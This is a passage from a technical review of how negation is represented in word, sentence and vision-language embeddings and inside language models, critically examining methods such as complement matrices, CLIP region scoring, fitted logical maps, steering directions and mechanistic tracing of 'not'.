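and the matrix M_not + M_a. For the phrase vector to be the partly reversed v_a, whatever the word a is, v_not must be zero and M_not must be the matrix that does the reversing. But "not blue" should affect other words in the same way as "blue", so M_not + M_a should equal M_a. That requires M_not to be zero, which contradicts the previous requirement.

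The main difficulty with the proposal is finding the domain and value parts. Kruszewski and colleagues see no way to extract suitable features for them from text on a large scale, and Hermann and colleagues did not test the map on real word vectors. The split would also have to depend on how a word is used, since "not blue" concerns colour when it describes a car and mood when it describes a person.

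### Reweighting the complement by context

Rodatz and colleagues keep the complement, I − X, but take the domain from outside the vector. They multiply the complement by a second matrix that represents the context people normally associate with the word. For a noun, this context is a weighted sum of the matrices for more general terms in WordNet. For example, "fruit" gets more weight than "entity" in the context for "apple".

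Their example uses four perpendicular axes for apple, orange, fig and movie, with "fruit" as the whole context.

| | Apple | Orange | Fig | Movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Apple" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I − X | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Context "fruit" | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |

The product excludes apples and movies, and it keeps oranges twice as likely as figs. Double negation fails again. Repeating the operation with the same context gives weights of 1/2 for apples, 2/9 for oranges, 5/36 for figs and 0 for movies, so "not not apple" favours apples but still includes other fruit.

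Rodatz and colleagues also tried the matrix inverse, which replaces each weight λ with 1/λ. Like I − X, it reverses the order of entailment and returns the original matrix when applied twice. But it is undefined if any weight is zero. They therefore treat the directions with zero and non-zero weights separately and mix the two results, but the mixture no longer satisfies double negation.

They tested the method on ratings collected by Kruszewski and colleagues. Participants judged on a scale from 1 to 5 how plausible sentences such as "This is not a radio, it is a dad" would be in conversation. Similarity to I − X alone correlated negatively with the ratings, because the complement gives the most weight to things unlike the original word. With context, the best correlation was 0.635.

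That result came from a wide search. The main comparison covered 12 ways of combining a negation with its context and six measures of similarity or entailment, and only 10 of the 72 correlations exceeded 0.4. The test is also weak for negation, because a method that ignores "not" can do well on this data. Kruszewski and colleagues had already found that the similarity between the two nouns predicts the ratings very well, close to the estimated upper limit.

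The approach also does not explain why "not happy" suggests "sad", because it favours words from similar contexts. It gives "apple" the same context whether the word refers to the fruit or the company. *Composing Conversational Negation* (Shaikh, Yeh and colleagues, 2021) extends the framework from single words to combinations of negated words.

### Whether one vector can represent "not cat"

Models such as CLIP represent each caption by one vector. *SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) offers a proof of its claim that no single vector can represent "not cat", because the phrase leaves open countless possibilities.

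Let each image have a vector x of length one. The claim is that no unit vector w, threshold β and positive margin δ satisfy both of these conditions:

- w · x ≥ β + δ for every image without a cat
- w · x ≤ β for every image with a cat

The proof assumes that one can pick m images without cats, x₁ to x_m, whose vectors are nearly orthogonal, with inner products of at most some small number γ. Adding up the condition for these images gives

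m(β + δ) ≤ w · (x₁ + … + x_m) ≤ ‖x₁ + … + x_m‖ ≤ √(m + γm(m − 1))

The middle step holds because the inner product of a unit vector with another vector cannot exceed the other vector's length. The last step expands the squared length of the sum. If γ shrinks to zero, then β + δ ≤ 1/√m. As m grows, this forces β + δ ≤ 0, and the paper concludes that δ cannot be positive.

This conclusion does not follow, because β can be negative. The reversed "cat" vector is a counterexample. Suppose images with cats have an inner product of at least 0.28 with the "cat" vector and all other images have at most 0.20. With the vector reversed, images with cats score at most −0.28 and all others score at least −0.20. Both conditions then hold with β = −0.28 and δ = 0.08, and β + δ = −0.20 is below zero, as the proof requires.

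The counterexample works whenever a threshold with a gap around it separates cats from other images. *SpaceVLM* assumes such a separation elsewhere, when it states that a single similarity threshold can decide whether an image belongs to a concept. The proof also never uses the condition on images with cats, so it cannot show that separating them from other images is impossible.

Its assumption about nearly orthogonal images is also doubtful. A finite-dimensional space can hold only finitely many unit vectors whose pairwise inner products stay below a fixed limit smaller than 1, so m cannot grow forever. The paper does not measure γ for real images. If γ were 0.25, the bound on β + δ would never fall below 0.5.

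The argument does support a weaker claim, that if the assumption about orthogonal images holds, no vector can have a clearly positive inner product with every image that lacks a cat. This matters when CLIP is used to choose between captions, because it compares their scores directly, without a separate threshold for each caption. In the example, an image without a cat might score 0.20 for "cat" and −0.20 for the reversed vector, so CLIP would choose "cat". A vector can therefore separate the two groups of images and still fail as a caption.

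### Scoring images by a region

Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues represent "A but not B" as a region of directions in CLIP's embedding space. A language model first splits the request into two positive captions. For a dog that is not on grass, these could be "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of grass". CLIP encodes the captions as unit vectors a and b, separated by an angle θ. The method draws a cap around each vector, containing every direction within an angle α of it. The region is the part of a's cap that lies outside b's cap.

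To score images, the method uses the centre of this region along the arc through a and b:

d = [sin(α + θ/2) a − sin(α − θ/2) b] / sin θ

The paper's formula has a plus sign before the second term, but its pseudocode has a minus sign, which the geometry requires. For example, suppose a and b have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the edge of each cap has a similarity of 0.9 to its centre. Then d is about 1.16a − 0.21b. Its similarity to b is 0.72, compared with 0.8 for a, and its similarity to a is still 0.99.

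The method therefore still scores each image with one vector, despite the claim that one vector is not enough. It is a milder version of Widdows's "a NOT b", which would subtract 0.8b and leave a similarity of only 0.6 to a. The two methods give the same direction when α + θ/2 is 90 degrees. If a and b are too far apart for their caps to overlap, the second term changes sign and the formula moves d towards the excluded concept. With the same caps, this happens when the similarity of a and b is below 0.62.

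The table shows results for CLIP. In the caption tests, the model chooses one of four captions for an image or video, so guessing would score 25%.

| Test | CLIP | With the region method |
|---|---|---|
| Caption choice, COCO images | 39.2% | 66.3% |
| Caption choice, COCO, when the right caption is a negation | 6.6% | 71.8% |
| Caption choice, VOC-2007 images | 37.9% | 81.1% |
| Caption choice, MSR-VTT videos | 31.6% | 58.0% |
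| Right image in the top five for a request with "not", COCO | 47.9% | 55.1% |
| Generated image includes A and omits B | 27.3% | 59.7% |

For image search, the equivalent score on requests without "not" was 54.8%, so the method closed the gap. It does not alter CLIP, and requests without a negation get the same results as before. On a chest X-ray test with two captions per image, it raised a medical model's accuracy from 45.5% to 67.4%. But for one version of CLIP already trained on negated captions, accuracy on captions that include one object and exclude another fell from 60.1% to 53.6% on COCO.

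The gains are hard to attribute to the region itself, partly because the language model has already identified the excluded concept, whereas plain CLIP has to extract it from the caption. The experimenters also fine-tuned that language model on small subsets of COCO and VOC-2007 and chose the cap size separately for each dataset, although sizes within the recommended range changed accuracy by at most about three points. They compared the method with fine-tuned versions of CLIP and with a trained scoring network, but not with simpler ways of subtracting b from a. The results therefore support subtracting some of the excluded concept, but they don't show whether using the caps to set the amount works better than subtracting a fixed fraction.

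## Maps for "not", "and" and "or" fitted to trained networks

The maps in the previous section come from theories of what "not" should do. Researchers can also start from a trained network, collect examples of how its vectors change under an operation, and look for the map that best reproduces those changes.

### Fitting a map and testing it

To fit a map for negation, researchers collect pairs of vectors, x for a plain statement and y for its negation. The simplest map is a shift, which adds the average of y − x to every vector. A more flexible map is a matrix N, chosen by least squares to minimize the sum of ‖Nx − y‖² over all pairs. A rotation is fitted the same way, but using only matrices that preserve lengths and angles.

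| Map | Result for x | Adjustable numbers in 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | x + s | 1,024 |
| Rotation | Rx | 523,776 |
| Matrix | Nx | 1,048,576 |

Suppose the training pairs are (2, 1) → (−2, 1) and (1, 3) → (−1, 3). The average difference is (−3, 0), so the shift sends the first vector to (−1, 1) instead of (−2, 1). The matrix that reverses the first coordinate fits both pairs exactly, but in two dimensions some matrix almost always fits two pairs. On a held-out third pair, (3, 2) → (−3, 2), the matrix gives the right answer and the shift gives (0, 2). For the same reason, a matrix in 1,024 dimensions can usually fit 1,000 training pairs exactly, even random ones, so only its score on held-out pairs is informative.

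Held-out scores also need baselines. A sentence and its negation share most of their words, so their vectors may be almost the same. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, a map that returns its input unchanged scores 0.9. A complicated map should beat both this baseline and the plain shift. The held-out pairs should include new topics and other ways to express negation, such as "fails to", because a map fitted only to sentences with "not" may reflect the extra word rather than the change in meaning. For interventions, the usual control is a random edit of the same size.

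### A communication game without language

Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, fitted such maps to a network that had never seen any language. The network learned a game in which a speaker saw up to 20 objects and which of them were targets. The listener saw only the objects and the speaker's message, a vector of 64 numbers, and had to find the targets by accepting or rejecting each object separately. Training rewarded only correct decisions.

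Andreas and Klein worked out what a message meant by keeping it fixed and giving the listener other scenes. The listener's decisions across all the scenes form a truth table for the message. They also had 4,170 descriptions that people had written for the same game, each with a logical form from which they could compute a table. They treated a message and a description as having the same meaning if their tables were identical. Two messages formed a negation pair if one matched a description and the other matched that description's negation.

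They fitted a matrix N to the negation pairs by least squares. For "and" and "or", they fitted a matrix M for each operation to groups of three messages, so that Mf + Mf′ came close to the message for the combination of f and f′. They then applied the matrices to messages from the test set and compared the listener's decisions with the logically correct ones.

| Operation | Prediction of the listener's decisions | Objects | Scenes | Whole tables |
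|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | Logical negation | 97% | 81% | 45% |
| "not" | Literal match | 50% | 12% | 3% |
| "or" | Logical "or" | 92% | 54% | 19% |
| "or" | Literal match | 58% | 9% | 1% |
| "and" | Logical "and" | 90% | 56% | 37% |
| "and" | Literal match | 81% | 19% | 1% |

The "objects" column gives the share of single decisions predicted correctly. The "scenes" column counts a scene only if every decision in it is right, and the last column counts a message only if every scene is right. If each object had an independent 3% chance of error, only about 81% of seven-object scenes would be entirely right. The literal baseline accepts only objects identical to one of the original targets. Random guessing would score 50% on objects and close to zero on the other two columns.

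The fitted matrix clearly works for negation. The object score for "and" is less impressive because the literal baseline already reaches 81%. That baseline is probably high because few objects meet both conditions, so rejecting most of them is usually right. The scene and table scores are better evidence for "and".

The form of the maps for "and" and "or" may explain part of their error. Since Mf + Mf′ equals M(f + f′), both operations depend only on the sum of the two messages. If "A and A" must give exactly the message for A, then 2Mf must equal f for every message, so M must halve its input. The same argument applies to "A or A", so the two operations would be the same map. De Morgan's law, which equates "not (A and B)" with "not A or not B", also implies that the two maps are the same if "not" is an exact sign reversal. The maps can still differ somewhat, because the listener can make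 the same decisions for different vectors.

A plot of the main directions of variation shows negation as roughly a reflection through a central point, like the recipe for antonyms in word embeddings. This is plausible for this game because a message contains only a rule for choosing objects, so the reflection can't damage unrelated content. "Not" also has its purely logical meaning here, since the listener must accept or reject every object.

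The matching procedure favours tidy cases, because it can use only messages that have the same truth table as a known description. Only 35% of test messages matched the most common human description of their own scene in this way. Andreas and Klein also did not compare N with a shift or a plain sign reversal, and they left open the effect of applying several operations in a row, including double negation. A later manuscript from Brown University, *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), describes a test of whether Llama models build complex rules from simple operators, but reports no results for it yet.

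### Rotations of sentence vectors

Many sentence encoders give every sentence a vector of length one, so the vectors lie on a sphere. Adding a shift generally moves a vector off the sphere. In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor and Alvarez (2025) proposed Rotor-Invariant Shift Estimation (RISE), which moves vectors along the sphere's surface instead.

For each pair, let n be the vector of the plain sentence and v the vector of the changed one. The method has three steps:

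1. Draw an arrow at n that points towards v along the surface. Its length is the angle between n and v, in radians.
2. Turn the sphere so that n lands on a fixed reference point. The arrow turns with it. Average the turned arrows over all pairs.
3. For a new sentence n*, turn the average arrow back to n* and move along it.

If the arrow at n* has length θ and points in the direction of the unit vector t, the predicted vector is

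v* = cos(θ) n* + sin(θ) t

For example, with the reference point (1, 0, 0) and a single training pair, (1, 0, 0) → (0.8, 0.6, 0), the angle is 0.64 radians (about 37 degrees), so the average arrow is (0, 0.64, 0). For a new sentence at (0, 1, 0), turning the arrow back gives (−0.64, 0, 0), and the prediction is (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The first sentence moved in the direction of the second axis and the new one moved against the first axis, whereas a constant shift would have moved both in the same direction.

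RISE does not satisfy the law of double negation. In the example, applying it a second time moves the vector another 37 degrees, to (−0.96, 0.28, 0), instead of returning it to (0, 1, 0). Freenor and Alvarez prove that the order of two different RISE operations barely matters if both movements are small, and they present this as strong evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. But the proof uses only the geometry of the sphere, so it would also hold for two small movements in random directions.

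They tested negation, politeness and conditionality (making a statement hold only under some condition). GPT-4.5 wrote 1,000 sentence pairs for each change in each of seven languages: English, Spanish, Japanese, Tamil, Thai, Arabic and Zulu. The score is the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors on held-out pairs. Across three encoders and all combinations of training and test language, the average was 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionality and 0.762 for politeness. Relative to random baselines, transfer to another language kept 77–95% of within-language performance.

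To test transfer between models, the researchers learned the arrows in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and then used a separate statistical mapping to convert them to the space of another encoder, bge-m3. The scores were 0.80–0.82 for English, around 0.70–0.75 for most other languages and 0.63–0.66 for Zulu.

The comparison with simpler maps matters most for the claim about rotation. BLiMP contains pairs of English sentences with small grammatical differences, and SICK contains English sentence pairs with labels such as "contradiction".

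| Method | BLiMP | SICK | Across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Average shift along the sphere | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| One rotation for all sentences | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

Taking the average shift without turning the arrows to a common reference point works about as well as RISE. A single fixed rotation is best on BLiMP but fails across languages, perhaps because it has enough parameters to learn the content of its training sentences. These results support a roughly constant shift for negation more than a rotation. Freenor and Alvarez conclude that methods built for the sphere work better than linear ones, but they did not include ordinary vector addition in their comparison.

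It also omits the baseline of leaving the sentence unchanged. The two sentences in a BLiMP pair are nearly identical, so copying the first could give a very high similarity. Without this baseline, readers can't tell whether a similarity of 0.79 for negation is a large improvement over copying the input or no improvement at all.

### Opposites and the direction of a shift

A constant movement can fit pairs that all run from plain to negated, but it cannot undo itself, so it should fail on opposites, which run both ways. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, point out that a constant shift would need

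possible − impossible = impossible − possible

This holds only if the two words have the same vector.

"Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces" studies word analogies in Llama-2-7b, such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. Activations contain spelling and other information besides meaning, which can interfere with the arithmetic. To reduce this interference, the researchers chose 80 attention heads that copy word meanings. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that move information between token positions. The researchers summed the matrices that determine what the chosen heads copy, then multiplied each activation by the sum. In their main comparison, this raised the share of correct nearest neighbours from 47% to 80%.

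The filtered space therefore contains consistent shifts for relations such as country and capital. Feucht and colleagues did not expect filtering to help with opposites, because removing interference cannot make one shift point both ways. For example, if "hot" were 1 and "cold" were −1 on a single axis, and the training pairs included both orders, the differences of −2 and 2 would average to zero and the fitted shift would do nothing.

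The order of the pairs can hide the problem. A standard set of opposites contains pairs such as "likely" and "unlikely", with the plain word first. A shift could partly fit these pairs by representing the prefix "un-", but the same shift would still fail to turn "unlikely" back into "likely".

### Function vectors for tasks about negation

Adding one vector can nevertheless make a language model produce opposites. When a prompt gives ten examples such as "old → young" and then a new word, the model can infer the task and answer with the new word's opposite. A function vector summarises such a task. To compute it, researchers find the attention heads that most influence the model's ability to do the task, average each head's output over many prompts, and add the averages. They then add this vector to an activation for a prompt without examples. A task vector serves the same purpose, but it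 is an activation taken from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation at the last token instead of being added to it.

This is consistent with the argument about shifts. The same added vector can specify the task for every word, and the later layers can then compute a different answer for each one.

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether such vectors form for two tasks about negated sentences. One was to copy the negation word, and the other was to identify the negation's scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". They tested GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B on sentences from a collection of reviews.

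With ten examples in the prompt, the models copied the right negation word 62.0% and 64.3% of the time, about the same as a simple baseline (64.7%). Accuracy on scope varied more with the answer format than it should for a model with a general grasp of scope. Qwen3-4B scored 76.0% when asked to write out the affected words, 32.6% when asked for only the last of them, and zero when asked to mark each word with a 0 or 1.

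In middle or late layers, function and task vectors for the negation word reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J-6B and 80% in Qwen3-4B, without examples in the prompt. For scope, accuracy ranged from 0% to 50%. These percentages count only test items that the model had answered correctly with ten examples, so the 90% for GPT-J-6B is about 56% of the full test set.

The successful vector represents an instruction to find the word "not", and doesn't turn a statement into its negation. The weak results for scope are more relevant to composition, because negating the right part of a sentence requires identifying what "not" applies to. Yanaka and Yamamoto note that these weak results could also be due to the difficulty of extracting several tokens at once.

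### A negation direction in CLIP

In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) looked for a negation direction in CLIP's text encoder. They had a language model negate 4,000 image captions in varied wording. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier on the final token's activations to separate the original captions from the negated ones. At layer 4, the classifiers reached at least 99% accuracy on test captions in all three versions of CLIP they tested.

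This shows that CLIP's text encoder keeps some information about negation. But a classifier can reach this accuracy by detecting words such as "no" and "without", even if the activation doesn't link them to the object they exclude.

The intervention mixes each activation h with the classifier's direction w, which has length one:

h′ = (1 − α) h + α ‖h‖ w

They used α = 0.13 at every layer. If h and w are orthogonal, this turns the activation by about 8.5 degrees and shortens it by 12%. Larger values of α made retrieval worse.

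For the main test, CLIP searched 25,000 images for matches to each of 900 short requests, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. A multimodal language model checked separately whether each result showed the right scene and whether it contained the excluded object. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the first image, or at least one of the first five, passed both checks.

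| Method | First image, 32B judge | First five, 32B judge | First image, 8B judge | First five, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.9 | 84.7 | 46.0 | 84.6 |
| CLIP retrained on 12 million negation examples | 53.1 | 88.0 | 55.9 | 89.3 |
| CLIP with steering | 54.3 | 98.0 | 53.7 | 94.0 |

Steering clearly improves on plain CLIP. Sammani and colleagues say it beats all the alternatives, but for the first image this is true only with the largest judge. On a second test with unusual scenes, such as a book not made of paper, steering raised the score from 0.60 to 0.80, a difference of two requests out of ten. The researchers do not report a comparison with random directions of the same length, which would show whether the learned direction is responsible for the gain.

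The requests already contain a negation, and the experiment uses the same direction for all of them. Unlike the region method in the previous section, this direction cannot specify which object to exclude, so that information has to come from the rest of the caption. The operation is therefore different from a map that turns "fridge" into "no fridge". The result suggests that CLIP's text encoder has a usable but weak signal for negation, and that strengthening it helps.

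### Comparing negation with other changes in meaning

A direction fitted only to negation might represent any large change in meaning rather than negation specifically. Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, compared six kinds of change to a sentence in four language models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 300 pairs of inputs for each kind of change. The two inputs in a pair had the same first sentence, and their second sentences differed in one respect.

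If the first sentence is "The company hired three new engineers last month", the second might start as "The company hired new engineers". Negating the verb gives "did not hire", replacing it with an opposite gives "fired", and changing the quantifier gives "hired no new engineers". The other changes replace "engineers" with a more general term ("staff"), a more specific one ("software engineers") or a different member of the same category ("designers").

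For each pair, Aljaafari and colleagues subtracted the original final-token activation from the changed one. Within each type of change, they removed the average difference and kept the subspace spanned by the four directions along which the remaining differences varied most. A classifier that used the differences' projections onto these subspaces identified the type of change with 84.8–99.0% accuracy, well above the accuracy with random subspaces.

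They also measured selectivity, the ratio of how strongly differences of one type project onto their own subspace to how strongly differences of the other types project onto it. A ratio of 1 means no preference. The average was 2.13 for more general terms but only 1.03 for negation. Negation could still involve a consistent shift, because the procedure removes the average difference before finding directions, so a constant shift with random variation around it could also give a ratio near 1.

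The intervention test measured how often adding a direction to the activations for the original sentence changed the model's answer to the one expected after the change in meaning. The direction was either the average difference or the main direction of variation, with random directions of the same length as a control. Steering worked in three of the four models but had almost no effect in Gemma3-4B, even though that model had the highest selectivity. The effects were considerably weaker at much smaller steering strengths.

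In Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference was better than the main direction of variation at producing four of the six changes, but worse at undoing each of the six. If each change were a pure constant shift, subtracting the average difference should work as well as adding it.

Negation, opposites and quantifier changes always turned "entails" into "contradicts", and the other three types of change always turned it into "neither". A vector that makes the model answer "contradicts" may therefore represent that answer rather than the negation of a sentence. Aljaafari and colleagues ran several checks for this, but they acknowledge that a full test would pair every type of change with every answer. At least one of the intended answers is also doubtful. They label "The company hired new staff" as not entailed, although hiring engineers means hiring staff, so steering the model to the intended answer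 for that type of change can make a correct answer wrong.

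## What language models do when they read "not"

The fitted maps describe how activations differ between plain and negated text, but not how a model produces the difference. Recent studies follow the effect of "not" through a model's layers as it reads ordinary prompts.

### Suppression and construction

Adding up separate contributions can explain how a model recalls the Colosseum's country, but it does not explain negation. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", "amphibian" favours "frog". "Not" favours no particular animal, because it can apply to any concept, so adding the two contributions would leave "frog" ahead.

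*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways a model could get the right answer. Under suppression, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers the scores of amphibians. Under construction, it first forms a vector for "not an amphibian", which then raises the scores of words such as "dog".

The final scores alone cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, because probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Raising the score of "dog" by 4 has the same effect on the choice between "dog" and "frog" as lowering the score of "frog" by 4. The evidence has to come from the model's intermediate layers. Earlier studies found attention heads that lower the scores of the words they attend to, which favours the suppression hypothesis.

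### Models respond to "not" but often answer wrongly

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 questions by hand, used GPT-4 to double the number, and put each question into four templates. This gave 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains a negation and the other usually has "indeed" in its place. Each pair has two candidate answers, such as "dog" for the negated prompt and "frog" for the positive one.

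Negative accuracy is the share of negated prompts for which the model scores "dog" above "frog". Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which the negation raises the score of "dog" relative to "frog". Suppose "dog" is 6 points behind "frog" in the positive prompt and 1 point behind in the negated one. This pair counts towards sensitivity because the model responded to "not", but the model's answer to the negated prompt is still wrong.

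The last column of the table shows negative accuracy after the researchers disabled attention in the later layers.

| Model | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity | Negative accuracy without late attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
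| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

A negative accuracy near 50% is not enough to show that a model is guessing, because a model that ignored "not" and guessed would also have a sensitivity near 50%. Averaging the scores of several suitable answers still gave a negative accuracy of only 53–64%, so the choice of answer words does not explain the result.

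Zhou and colleagues disabled attention by restricting the heads at the last token of the prompt to attend only to that token and the first one, which carries no meaning. The heads already gave these two tokens 64–80% of their attention, so the edit is fairly mild. Making it from a middle or late layer onwards raised negative accuracy by 8 to 21 percentage points. They conclude that some late heads implement a shortcut that promotes words associated with "amphibian" whether or not the prompt negates it.

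The gains are somewhat overestimated, because the researchers chose the best starting layer for each model on the same prompts they used to measure the gains. Even then, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so late attention can explain only part of the errors.

The shortcut seems to form early in training. In versions of OLMo-2 saved during training, negative accuracy first fell sharply, then rose and levelled off. The model was sensitive to negation from an early stage.

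### From the word "not" to an alternative

The researchers traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process "not Y", where Y is the negated phrase. They first tested whether the activation at the end of Y contains information about the preceding "not". By layer 4, a linear classifier could use that activation to tell negated from positive prompts almost perfectly, so early attention heads copy some information about "not" to the position of Y. A plot of the activations shows the negated ones displaced from the positive ones in a roughly constant direction.

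To find which layers carry this information to the end of the prompt, Zhou and colleagues disabled attention at the last token a few layers at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell sharply when they disabled it around layer 14, rose when they disabled it around layer 17, and changed little for much later layers. They got similar results when they copied attention outputs from the positive prompt into the run on the negated prompt and checked whether the model switched back to the wrong answer.

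They then used the logit lens to examine what the important heads contribute. This method compares an intermediate vector directly with the model's output vectors to see which words the vector would promote. The attention outputs promoted "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

The language model gpt-oss-120b checked the ten most promoted words at each of layers 10 to 18. In more than 80% of examples, it found a word related to "not Y" in at least one layer. In more than 30%, it found words related to Y among the most suppressed words. In Llama-3.1-8B, both counts peaked at layer 14, where disabling attention did the most damage.

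Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms, with construction the more important. The match between the peak and the damage supports their view that these outputs carry the negation. But the comparison of 80% with 30% is biased towards construction, because for "not in Asia", a word for any other part of the world counts as evidence of construction, while only words about Asia count as evidence of suppression. The annotator also has 90 chances per example to find a suitable word, ten in each of nine layers. The paper reports no rate for mismatched prompts, which would show how often a suitable word appears by accident.

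After attention, each layer applies a feed-forward network, or MLP, to each token position separately. To see how the MLPs use the constructed vector, the researchers applied sparse autoencoders to Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature at layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The researchers found interpretable features like this for eight of the roughly 20 prompts they inspected. For the rest, the features were unclear or the autoencoder failed to reproduce the relevant part of the activation. The words that features suppressed were mostly uninterpretable, which also favours construction, although the sample is small.

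### Repeating the answer that "not" excludes

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studies questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" A model that answers "Madrid" has given the one city the question excludes.

The test uses 105,048 pairs of plain and negated prompts, built from six existing benchmarks that cover facts, reasoning and questions about images. The negations use "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". The test counts only questions that a model answers correctly without the negation. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether the model repeated its answer under negation and whether any new answer was of the right kind, such as another city.

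| Model | Repeats its answer under negation | New answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 37.4% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 95.3% |

The Llama and OLMo figures leave out the image questions. The judge agreed with human annotators on 98% of decisions about repetition, so misjudged answers are unlikely to explain the high rates. Some of the high rates might be due to the strangeness of the questions, since few people ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model could treat the "not" as a slip. The researchers checked that the questions were grammatical and clear, but deliberately did not require them to sound natural.

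Models were more likely to repeat an answer that the question had excluded when they were more confident in it. They also favoured certain answers to negated questions. For example, a model that often answers "Paris" when asked which city is not a country's capital will often be right about Spain and wrong about France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that Yoon and colleagues could evaluate, models repeated the excluded answer more often when it was also their favourite.

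### A shared change at the final token

To study the mechanism, Yoon and colleagues used only cases where a model had given a suitable alternative. Their main analysis covers 1,540 such pairs in Gemma 3-12B. They measured how much an edit undoes the effect of "not" on the model's preference between the original answer and the alternative. For example, if "not" changes the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "Madrid" from −4 to 2, an edit that brings the difference back to 0.5 undoes 25% of the effect.

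They first blocked attention routes between particular groups of tokens by replacing the information each route carries with the information from the plain prompt. Blocking the route from "not" to the relation words, such as "the capital of", undid 15.1% of the effect at layers 8–11. Blocking the route from the relation words to the final token undid 21.9% at layers 22–25. Blocking the direct route from "not" to the final token undid only 1.3%.

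Next they subtracted the final-token activation of each plain prompt from the final-token activation of its negated version. These changes were very similar across examples. At layer 22, the average cosine similarity between each change and the mean change was 0.853, so on average at least 73% of a change's squared length lies along the direction of the mean change, and the rest can depend on the question.

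The intervention subtracted the mean change from the final token of a negated prompt. This restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases in Gemma 3-12B. The table compares four models at a fixed layer and standard strength. Its third and fourth columns give the share of prompts for which each model returns its original answer.

| Model | Layer | Without the edit | After subtraction | Effect of "not" undone |
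|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 18 | 13.8% | 40.1% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 24 | 4.6% | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24 | 19.6% | 19.7% | −1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 1.1% | 11.6% | 0.5% |

The edit had no visible effect in Llama 3.1-8B at layer 24, probably because that layer was too late. The effect peaked at layer 13, close to the layer that Zhou and colleagues found important in the model's base version. In a follow-up on factual questions, subtracting the change at layer 14 undid 21.0% of the effect of "not" in Llama. The result remained weak in Qwen3.5-9B, where subtracting the change at layer 16 undid 5.0%.

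Even in Gemma 3-12B, subtraction at one token left about three quarters of the change in preference. Other token positions still contained information about the negation, and later layers could use it. The paper does not report the effect of subtracting a random vector of the same length, or how similar the changes would be after inserting another word, such as "really".

### From the shared change to "Paris"

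Because the change is shared across questions, later layers have to produce the specific answer, such as "Paris" for one question and "Rome" for another. Yoon and colleagues identify three effects in these layers. Some heads attend less to the subject of the question, "Spain", from which the model retrieves "Madrid". Other heads attend more to the relation words and raise the scores of cities in general. Individual MLP neurons then promote particular candidates.

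One head at layer 31 illustrates the first effect. When negation succeeded, the share of its attention on the subject fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. But restoring what this head read from the subject undid only 0.8% of the effect of "not". Restoring the complete outputs of the five heads whose attention changed most undid 21.4%, against 2.1% for random heads. Restoring 256 selected neurons undid 24.7%, and restoring these neurons and the five heads together undid only 35.2%.

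In a further test, the researchers subtracted the shared change from Gemma 3-12B, then reset the selected heads and neurons to the values they normally have under negation. The reset reduced the share of original answers from 56.6% to 17.4%, so much of the shared change takes effect through these components. The other three models showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

The neurons suppress answers more than their description suggests. When the researchers doubled the neurons' response to negation, the log-probability of the original answer (such as "Madrid") fell by 8.3 on average, and that of the alternative (such as "Paris") fell by 1.1. The alternative became more likely relative to the original, although both became less likely on average.

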